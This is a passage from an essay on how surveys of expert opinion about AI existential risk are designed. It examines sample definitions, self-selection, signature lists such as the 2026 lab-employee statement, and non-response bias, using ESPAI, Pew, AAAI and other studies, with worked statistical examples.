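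As in ESPAI, respondents had to assume that advanced AI would exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The threshold for advanced AI was lower than in ESPAI, since machines only had to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The table gives each group's average.

| Group | Approached | Replied | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
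|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI society | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited | 100 | 29 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The AGI group was gloomier than the others, but it also gave more of its probability to the two extreme outcomes, 52% against 28% among the most-cited researchers. Its members expected faster progress, which helps to explain this. The typical AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of first matching them, while the typical most-cited researcher gave 50%. People who expect human-level machines to lead quickly to superintelligence will probably expect the result to be either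 wonderful or terrible.

More surprisingly, the philosophers gave catastrophe an 18% chance, although Müller and Bostrom describe them as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. This is probably because they were asked to assume the machines would exist, so their doubts about progress couldn't lower the estimate. A researcher who recruits sceptics of AI progress will not necessarily get people who think advanced AI would be safe.

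The paper's abstract gives a single figure for all four groups, a chance of "about one in three" that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. That figure depends heavily on who replied. The Oxford and Thessaloniki conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and their average estimates for the two bad outcomes combined were 36% and 35%. The Greek researchers gave 19% and the most-cited researchers 21%, so a survey of only those two groups would have produced a figure of about one in five. For existential catastrophe alone, counting each group equally would have lowered the overall figure from 18% to 14%.

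The results from the smaller groups deserve caution. With 29 replies, one person switching from 0% to 100% moves the average by more than three percentage points, so the gap between 6% and 8% means nothing. A couple of unusual respondents are less likely to explain the much larger gap between the AGI attendees and the two technical groups, but response rates also ranged from 10% to 65%, and Müller and Bostrom's attempt to question non-respondents produced only three more answers.

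### Three recent samples

More recent surveys define experts quite differently. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used one of the broadest definitions. Its experts lived in the United States, did work or research related to AI, and had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS and two on AI ethics, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and a healthcare summit.

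The team found 8,377 names and received 1,013 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 12%. Despite the business events, 66% of respondents worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. About 40% were still students, so many of the survey's "AI experts" were not veteran engineers.

Of these experts, 20% considered it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, and 46% considered it unlikely. "Major harm" could mean many things besides unfriendly advanced AI, so these figures can't be sorted into the positions. The breakdowns by group are more useful here, because they show that the balance between men and women on a list can matter more than the balance between universities and companies. About 63% of company staff expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 55% of university staff, while 63% of men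 expected this, compared with 36% of women. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, and an equal split would have lowered the overall figure from 56% to about 50%.

Experts' answers differ more by employer when the question is about companies. Sixty percent of the university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the company experts.

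AAAI (2025) used two groups for its report on the future of AI research. One was a panel of 24 experienced researchers whom Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, selected to write the report with her. They included Russell, Brooks, Dietterich and Etzioni, who disagree about most of this subject. A panel chosen for variety is a good way to hear all the arguments, but it can't show how common each view is among experts, because the person who selects the members also decides how many hold each view.

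AAAI therefore surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. About two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents seem to have been fairly sceptical of the methods behind today's leading systems. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic of the kind that dominated early AI. O'Donovan and colleagues also quote AAAI's finding that 76% of respondents considered scaling up current approaches unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced so much since then that they might answer differently now.

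The 475 respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so each topic had its own, smaller group of experts. Only 36% answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that Brooks chaired. Of those, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The chapter includes a warning that its respondents selected themselves, which is fair, since people who are annoyed by hype are the most likely to want to answer questions about it.

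At the other extreme from Pew's thousand respondents, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed just 25 people in August and September 2025. (This is separate from Field's survey that found two viewpoints.) They invited 182 researchers, whom they found in three ways:

- Seven participants came from literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".
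- Eight came from relevant workshops at two large machine-learning conferences.
- Ten came through personal contacts and through other participants, whom the team asked to recommend people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them.

Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. This is an unusually large share from the laboratories, whose staff are hard to reach through public lists. Twenty participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

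Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random, so the 80% figure doesn't describe AI researchers in general. They make no claim about a consensus because they wanted to learn *why* people disagree, and their sample suits that purpose well. The laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while several academics expected major obstacles, and the interviews include both sides' reasons.

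These distinctions tend to disappear when other people quote the results. One highlight in the opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the views of "experts" on job losses and then their forecasts of how fast workplaces will adopt AI. The views on job losses come from Pew's conference authors and speakers, but the forecasts apparently come from a separate expert panel run by a forecasting institute. A reader would naturally assume that they were the same people.

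### The circularity problem

Surveying only people who understand the arguments about friendly AI would exclude those who merely work in a related field, much as a survey about heart surgery would exclude dentists. But people mostly study these arguments in depth because they already find them convincing, or at least interesting, and those who find them silly at first usually stop reading, so the sample would lean toward people sympathetic to the arguments.

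Suppose 1,000 machine-learning researchers hear the argument that advanced AI will be dangerous by default, and 100 of them find it convincing. Half of those 100 go on to study it seriously, compared with only 5% of the other 900. That makes 50 believers and 45 doubters who have studied the argument. Even if studying it changes nobody's mind, 53% of those who studied it accept it, compared with 10% of all the researchers. A survey of only those who studied the argument would make it seem that studying it persuades people, because the researchers who were already convinced were more likely to study it.

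The opposite rule, which requires only a paper on machine learning, is no better, because most of the people who qualify may never have studied the question. Perhaps the 900 doubters are sceptical out of ignorance and would change their minds if they read more. A single survey can't distinguish between these two explanations, because specialists would be more worried than everyone else under either one.

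By searching the literature, Field and colleagues could find defenders and critics of the intelligence explosion, but not people who thought the idea too foolish to write about. Their participants also described strong social pressures. One said that an academic who raises the subject risks being taken for a "crackpot", while laboratory staff reported that their leaders encourage them to discuss it. Some mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the laboratories. If so, the views of the two groups move further apart without anybody learning anything new.

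The ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers close to everyone else's, which hints that studying it doesn't change people's answers much. But these respondents had chosen how much to think about it. A better test would be to pay a random sample of machine-learning researchers to spend a week on the best arguments from every side, then compare their answers with those of a similar group who hadn't.

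### How a novice can recognise an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the general version of this problem in his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* A novice has to choose between experts who disagree, but lacks the knowledge to judge the subject directly. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, what third parties think of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

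Novices can judge experts by their arguments to some extent. They may not be able to tell whether an argument is sound, but they can often notice when one of two experts answers the other's objections and gets no answer to their own. Unfortunately, this method rewards people who are good at debating, and nobody can use it to sort thousands of names.

For surveys, Goldman's most important argument is that additional experts strengthen a case only if they reached their views at least partly independently. If a guru's 1,000 followers repeat whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence. This is a serious problem for samples built through personal recommendations, and for a safety community in which many people learned the arguments from the same few authors. It also applies to sceptics. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people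 take a failure to criticise as a sign of ignorance.

Choosing experts by their credentials is also circular, because the people who award credentials belong to one group or another. A machine-learning professor can certify that somebody understands neural networks, but experts also disagree about whether that understanding qualifies a person to predict the behaviour of a superintelligence.

Employees of AI laboratories may do better financially if the public believes their products can be made safe, and some safety organisations depend on donors who believe the danger is serious. These interests are reasons for caution about both groups, but they don't show that anyone is wrong, and they aren't enough to decide who counts as an expert.

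Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Somebody who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so experts have no direct track record on friendly AI, but they have made related predictions. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey could pick several research approaches that might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs. The most common choice was cognitive science, at 48%. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks and 36% chose large datasets, which are the basis of today's leading AI systems.

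The four groups' answers to this question differed significantly only on emulating a whole human brain, so no group stands out as having foreseen how AI would develop. The AGI attendees expected human-level machines around 2040, about a decade earlier than the Greek and most-cited researchers did, and recent progress makes their date look like the better guess. But being right about when AI will arrive doesn't make someone right about whether it will be friendly.

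### What climate scientists and philosophers have done

Other fields have had to decide whether specialists' opinions deserve more weight. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures. They invited 10,257 people and 3,146 replied. About 82% of all respondents said yes, but only 47% of the economic geologists did. Among climate specialists who mainly published on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) said yes.

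In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers approached 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 took part. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) reports that about 15% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that God exists, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion.

The two patterns look the same, but few people would interpret them the same way. Climate specialists work with temperature records and models that others can test, so it is reasonable to think their knowledge explains their near-unanimity. Many philosophers of religion presumably believed in God before they chose their subject, and few atheists would treat the survey as a reason to believe in God.

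AI safety has something in common with both the philosophy of religion and climate science. Its main arguments concern systems that nobody has built, and many researchers entered the field because they already found those arguments persuasive, which is closer to the philosophy of religion. But safety researchers can also run experiments on existing AI and publish results that sceptics can check. The more their views rest on such results, the more sensible it is to treat them like climate scientists. For now, adopting the specialists' average as "the expert view" would assume an answer to a question that is still open.

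Doran and Zimmerman and the PhilPapers team surveyed a broad population and published the specialists' answers separately, so readers could see how the specialists differed from the wider group and decide for themselves what the difference meant.

### A rule that can be applied

Researchers surveying opinion on friendly AI can set the criteria for who counts as an expert before seeing any opinions, sample several groups, and report each group's results separately.

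The organisers should publish their criteria before they send the first invitation, listing which conferences, companies, publications and dates count in enough detail that a stranger could produce the same list of experts. Otherwise it is too easy to justify criteria later that give the desired results. For example, somebody who wanted alarming results from Müller and Bostrom's data could plausibly argue that people who attend AGI conferences are the real experts on AGI, and somebody who wanted reassuring ones could plausibly insist on published researchers from a professional society.

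The criteria should also not depend on people's opinions, even indirectly. "Has published on whether advanced AI can be controlled, on any side" is better than "works on AI safety" because it includes critics such as LeCun. It still excludes people who think the question isn't worth a paper, which is one reason to sample other groups.

Four groups would cover most of the disagreement: authors at leading machine-learning venues, technical staff at frontier laboratories, people who have published on the control of advanced AI, and philosophers and social scientists who study AI. The organisers can draw the authors at random from published lists. They will probably have to find many of the laboratory staff through recommendations. If so, they should start with several people who disagree with each other and state that this part of the sample isn't random. They also need to decide in advance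 how to handle people who belong to two groups. Müller and Bostrom sent such people one questionnaire and counted the reply in both groups, which works well as long as nobody adds up the groups to get the number of respondents.

A survey should measure how well respondents know the arguments, rather than admit only those who know them. If it asks everyone how much they have read about friendly AI, and perhaps a few factual questions about the main arguments on each side, readers can compare the answers of informed and uninformed people within each group. They can then see how large any difference is, though they can't be sure that reading caused it.

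Reporting each group's answers separately makes some results harder to quote. Müller and Bostrom's figure for existential catastrophe becomes "between 6% and 24%, depending on the group" instead of 18%. Separate reporting also shows which results don't depend on the choice of experts. For example, all four of their groups, including the AGI conference attendees, thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

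## How people sort themselves into camps before a survey begins

Even organisers who publish fair criteria have to find people through the jobs, events and mailing lists those people chose for themselves. Researchers who worry about AI are more likely than their colleagues to work on safety, attend talks about extinction and sign open letters. People's own choices, which depend partly on their opinions, therefore determine who gets counted. This is called *self-selection*. It happens before organisers send any invitations, so even a 100% response rate wouldn't fix it.

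### Three surveys of people who were already interested

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Around 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same short questionnaire before and after the event. Before the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment was in the 40–60% band (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). In ESPAI, the median answer to almost the same question was 5%.

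Some of that gap comes from the question. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out governments stepping in. They also asked people to choose one of seven bands rather than write in their own answer. The middle band was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people with no idea. AI had also advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys. Their audience was mostly not expert, since half of the 89 worked outside academia, 15% were retired and only ten called their knowledge of the arguments "expert level".

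Another of their questions shows self-selection more clearly because other surveys had used the same wording. It asked whether people agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The talk's later date may explain part of the difference, but more of it is probably because the book's title attracted people who already agreed.

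Professional meetings also attract a selected group. The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small meeting for leading people in AI safety and related fields. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the lowest matched the median in ESPAI. The summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war, but that probably doesn't explain why nobody gave an answer as low as 1%.

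Several critics objected to describing these respondents as the field's leaders and key thinkers. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly for belonging to one intellectual circle, recommended memos on the danger of a small group using AI to seize power, and then polled the attendees about priorities. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that problem. The organisers accepted that they had selected people who care about existential risk. But they thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos, and said the attendees' own votes had made those memos prominent. Another critic pointed out that selection also affects forecasts of *when* advanced AI will arrive, because people who expect it to take a century have little reason to lead a safety organisation. People who worry mainly about today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely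 to attend.

Even insiders can misjudge a community like this. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports their median estimates of the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been: 20% because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the first. Only 11 of the 19 such researchers who replied (58%) did so.

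Bensinger did not have a proper list of the people he was surveying. At most organisations, a contact passed the questions on. OpenAI's contact posted them in an 85-person chat channel and asked people to reply only if they fitted his description, so people had to decide for themselves whether they qualified. Bensinger checked whether his own colleagues at MIRI, which is known for its pessimism, had replied more often than others. They made up 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. This is only mildly reassuring, since 17 of the 44 respondents named none. He also noticed that people with high estimates tended to leave many more comments, so anyone who judged the community's views by the comments would think it more pessimistic than it was.

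| Survey | How people got in | Answers | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Published at a leading AI venue | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Worked on long-term AI risk | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Summit, 2026 | Attended a meeting on existential risk | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
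| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Attended a public talk about extinction from AI | 89 | As in ESPAI, if companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | 40–60% |

Self-selection also affects ESPAI. Kestin and Soares point out that career choices could make AI researchers' estimates too low, presumably because the most worried people avoid the field. The ESPAI median reasonably describes the views of people who publish AI research, but it isn't a neutral baseline for measuring how distorted everyone else's opinions are.

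### What a signature list can measure

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon advance faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Stan notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that they wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

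The list is good evidence that more than a thousand people inside these companies support the request, so outsiders aren't the only ones worried. It can't show what share of employees agree, because it doesn't include those who read the statement and declined to sign.

Andrew Trask tried to estimate the share who signed by dividing the signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

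| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The 4% of these employees who signed are not necessarily the only ones who are worried. The other 96% includes people who disagreed with the statement, people who never saw it and people who agreed but don't sign letters. It may even include some who thought the statement too weak, as Soares did when he complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Trask's figures are therefore consistent with anything from about 10% to 100% of Anthropic's staff supporting the request.

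The shares are also rough. The Google row apparently divides the number of signatures from the whole company by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. Many signatories wouldn't count as experts under most definitions. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on launch day, includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

People also did not decide independently of their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employer's endorsement makes signing safer and may make refusing awkward. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, perhaps because they worry more, their chief executive had signed, or their friends were passing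 the statement around. Some people may still have felt exposed, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories on launch day were anonymous.

The signatories' reasons varied as well. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several who signed despite reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, mainly wanted people to know that others see a need for coordination, and he hoped the companies would voluntarily start designing the mechanisms for it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and must slow down to survive.

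This variety was partly deliberate. Mowshowitz praises the wording because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. That probably made the petition better, but it also makes the list of signatories useless for counting camps, since people who think alignment needs five more years of work could sign alongside people who think it is impossible.

The total also depends on publicity. It had risen to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about it. Employees' opinions probably changed little in those five days, but many more of them had presumably heard of the statement.

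People who announce their own P(doom) select themselves in much the same way. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers then spoke up, including Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, who said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading researchers give odds of 10%, 20% or far higher, and asked why companies were building something that its own builders believe could destroy humanity. But a researcher whose estimate was 0.1% had little reason to announce it that week.

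Coxon's resignation also changed who a survey of Anthropic's staff would reach. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee, but a staff survey in October would have missed him. If other alarmed employees leave, the average employee will seem calmer even if nobody has changed their mind.

People may also choose which company to work for based on their views. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but are racing to get there first. This is the impression of one person who was angry with both companies, but it is still a good reason to sample each laboratory separately instead of treating "laboratory staff" as a single group.

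### Does study cause worry, or does worry cause study?

Experts who know AI safety concepts tend to be more worried than other experts. Two studies help show whether they learned the concepts or became worried first.

Field (2025) measured how familiarity with AI safety concepts related to views on AI risk among 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. One concept was "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Another was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar people were with it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are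 overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But about 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, and he recruited most of them through a single AI safety fellowship. They had good reason to know the vocabulary, and almost all rejected the idea that an off switch is enough.

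A small group like this can produce much of the pattern on its own. Suppose there are 100 respondents, including nine safety researchers who all know about scalable oversight and all reject the off switch. About 23% of Field's respondents knew the concept, so assume that 14 of the other 91 know it too. If knowing it makes no difference to those 14, about six of them (41%) will trust the off switch. Then about 25% of the 23 people who know the concept will trust it, compared with 41% of everyone else. The safety researchers would have created a gap of about 16 points, when the real gap was 26. If they were already worried when they joined the field, those 16 points don't reflect any effect of study. The simplest check would be to recalculate the figures without the safety researchers.

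Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem, because he decided at random what each person would read. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings:

- a summary by Russell of the worries about alignment
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
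- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner

The fourth was a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction, and it served as the comparison.

Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different texts had similar effects. This counts against the idea that experts dismiss the risk only because nobody has shown them a good argument. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of study.

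The Harvard audience seems to point the other way. Kestin and Soares asked how much people had known about the arguments before that day, and compared their estimates before and after the event:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
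| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The arguments persuaded some newcomers, at least for the evening. The drop among the self-described experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although their answers were anonymous. They had also chosen to come, so they may have been easier to persuade than other newcomers.

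If hearing the arguments raises people's estimates and the effect lasts, people who had already heard them should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. But Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity with the arguments and people's estimates before the event. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may meet counterarguments that cancel it out. Self-selection could also hide a real link. Unworried newcomers are unlikely to spend an evening at a talk about extinction, so the newcomers in the room were probably more worried than newcomers elsewhere.

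Together, the two studies suggest that a first encounter with the arguments can move people who are new to them, while a short text has little effect on experts. Neither shows that prolonged study makes people more worried. People who are already worried may choose to enter the field, which would explain the link that Field found at least as well.

### How to reduce the problem

Survey organisers can't undo people's career choices, but they can avoid selecting for opinion a second time by not recruiting from petitions or the guest lists of events about AI risk. If they want safety researchers, they should recruit them through many employers, so that no single fellowship or institute dominates the group.

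They should then choose people at random within each employer or venue. Suppose Anthropic let researchers draw 300 names at random from its staff directory. If Trask's figure is right, about 29 of those people would have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The questionnaire could ask everyone whether they saw the statement, whether they signed it, and why or why not, which would reveal what non-signatories think. The organisers could also use the signature list to check whether supporters were more likely to reply. If 30% of respondents had signed, instead of about 10%, the organisers would know that supporters had been much more willing to answer.

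To find out whether worry leads people to study AI safety or studying it makes them worried, researchers would need to follow newcomers over time. They could survey a whole intake of machine-learning doctoral students in their first month, before most have chosen a speciality, and again every year, including those who leave for industry. If the future safety researchers are already more worried than their classmates in the first month, worry probably influenced their choice. If they start out like everyone else and become worried later, study is a better explanation, though spending every day with worried colleagues might have the same effect. Oversubscribed safety fellowships could help test this by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants and then surveying both those who got in and those who didn't.

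The number of people who declare a view does not show what share of the field holds it. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh posted *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, a set of polls that any reader of the forum could answer, and planned to compare the results with the answers of 14 alignment researchers. The comparison can show where the two groups differ, but neither group represents alignment researchers in general.

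A survey that starts from a defined list can at least count people on both sides, whereas people who oppose a petition don't sign it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports such a survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Whether that figure holds for AI researchers in general depends on how the survey's organisers found the people they questioned.

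## Who answers the survey and who does not

Most AI researchers who receive a survey don't answer it. About 15% of those who received ESPAI in 2023 did. If the other 85% think differently from the respondents, the results are wrong, an error statisticians call *non-response bias*. This is in addition to any self-selection.

### How much the missing answers can matter

Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey, 150 answer, and 60 of those (40%) say they are worried about advanced AI. The example would work with any other position, but 40% is close to the share of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

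The true share among all 1,000 is an average of respondents and non-respondents, weighted by the size of each group. If r is the response rate, then:

true share = r × (share among respondents) + (1 − r) × (share among non-respondents)

The organisers observe only the share among respondents. Subtracting the true share from it gives the bias:

observed share − true share = (1 − r) × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents)

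Nonresponse bias depends on what share of the experts don't answer and how much their views differ from those of the experts who do. A survey with a 60% response rate and a 30-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents is off by 12 points, while one with a 15% response rate and a 5-point gap is off by only about 4.

Nobody knows the size of the gap, but we can calculate it if we assume how much more likely worried researchers were to answer. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 researchers are worried, and 24% of them answer, compared with 12% of the others. That produces 60 worried respondents and 90 unworried ones, which matches the observed result. In this case, 40% of respondents are worried, compared with 25% of all the researchers.

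If worried people answer k times as often as others, the odds of being worried are k times as high among respondents as in the whole group. Dividing the observed odds of 60 to 90, or 0.67, by k therefore gives the odds for the whole group. For k = 2, these are 0.33, or one worried person for every three who aren't.

| How often worried people answer, relative to others (k) | Worried people who answer | Others who answer | True share worried |
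|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Equally often | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 times as often | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| Twice as often | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| Three times as often | 33% | 11% | 18% |

All five rows produce the same 150 replies, so the replies can't show which row is correct.

Without any assumption about the 850 non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them is worried, to 91%, if all of them are. The width of such a range always equals the share of people who didn't answer. Election polls look even worse by this standard. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski that raised one poll's error from the reported figure of about 3% to about 49%.

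Hardly anyone believes the extremes, but they show which conclusions follow from the replies and which depend on the organisers' assumptions. Sixty worried people out of 1,000 are enough to support Grace's point that some AI researchers worry. Any claim about "40% of AI researchers" also needs an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

### Why thousands of replies don't help

ESPAI had 2,778 respondents, and the usual margin of error for a 40% result from that many people is about 2 points either way. That margin covers only the luck of a random draw. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out what happens when people's opinions affect whether they answer. For any sample:

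error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ measures how much opinions vary. The remaining term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between holding an opinion and answering the survey. It is close to zero in a truly random sample, because selection does not depend on opinions.

To see how much a biased sample is worth, one can ask how small a random sample would have errors of the same typical size. The squared error of a random sample of n people is about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives:

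n = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

The 2,778 ESPAI respondents were about 14% of the people on the address list, counting those whose e-mail bounced. If the correlation between responding and the answer a person would give to a question was 0.05, which most researchers would call tiny, the survey would contain about as much information on that question as 65 random replies (0.14/0.86 × 400 ≈ 65).

A modest difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.05. At that correlation, an observed share of 40% means that worried people answered about 1.3 times as often as others and that the true share was about 34%. If they answered twice as often, the correlation would be about 0.14 and the survey would be as accurate as a random sample of eight people.

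The formula doesn't include the number of invitations. If ten times as many researchers were invited and the same fraction answered, there would be ten times as many replies, but the effective sample size would still be 65 as long as the correlation stayed the same. Meng warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" because the reported margin of error would shrink anyway.

The correlation cannot be calculated from the replies alone, since they come only from people who answered. Elections are a rare case in which the true result is known later. Meng used a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the pollsters. With that correlation, replies from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as replies from 400 people chosen at random.

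Chooi repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 Americans. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but Trump's supporters were still underrepresented. In Texas, 4,222 replies predicted Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as 19 replies from a random sample would have. Some of that loss of accuracy came from including people who didn't vote, but the bias remained among confirmed voters.

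Meng's formula assumes that people report their opinions accurately, so its correlation covers only errors in who answers. *Big data, big problems* (2021) raises this objection in defending a large COVID survey that overestimated vaccination rates. It also argues that a biased survey can still be good at detecting trends.

The share of ESPAI respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. If the same kinds of people answered each time, most of the nonresponse bias cancels out when the two results are compared. The rise is therefore more reliable than either percentage, although growing publicity about AI risk could have changed who answered.

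### How ESPAI recruited its respondents

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The 2,778 people who replied were 15% of those with working addresses.

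The team announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. It also paid $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for about 16 minutes' work. In a trial, the team offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. This is probably the survey's best protection against bias by opinion, because people can't easily decline a survey over questions they don't know it contains. Some recipients could still have guessed that it covered risk, since the e-mails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which had been widely publicised.

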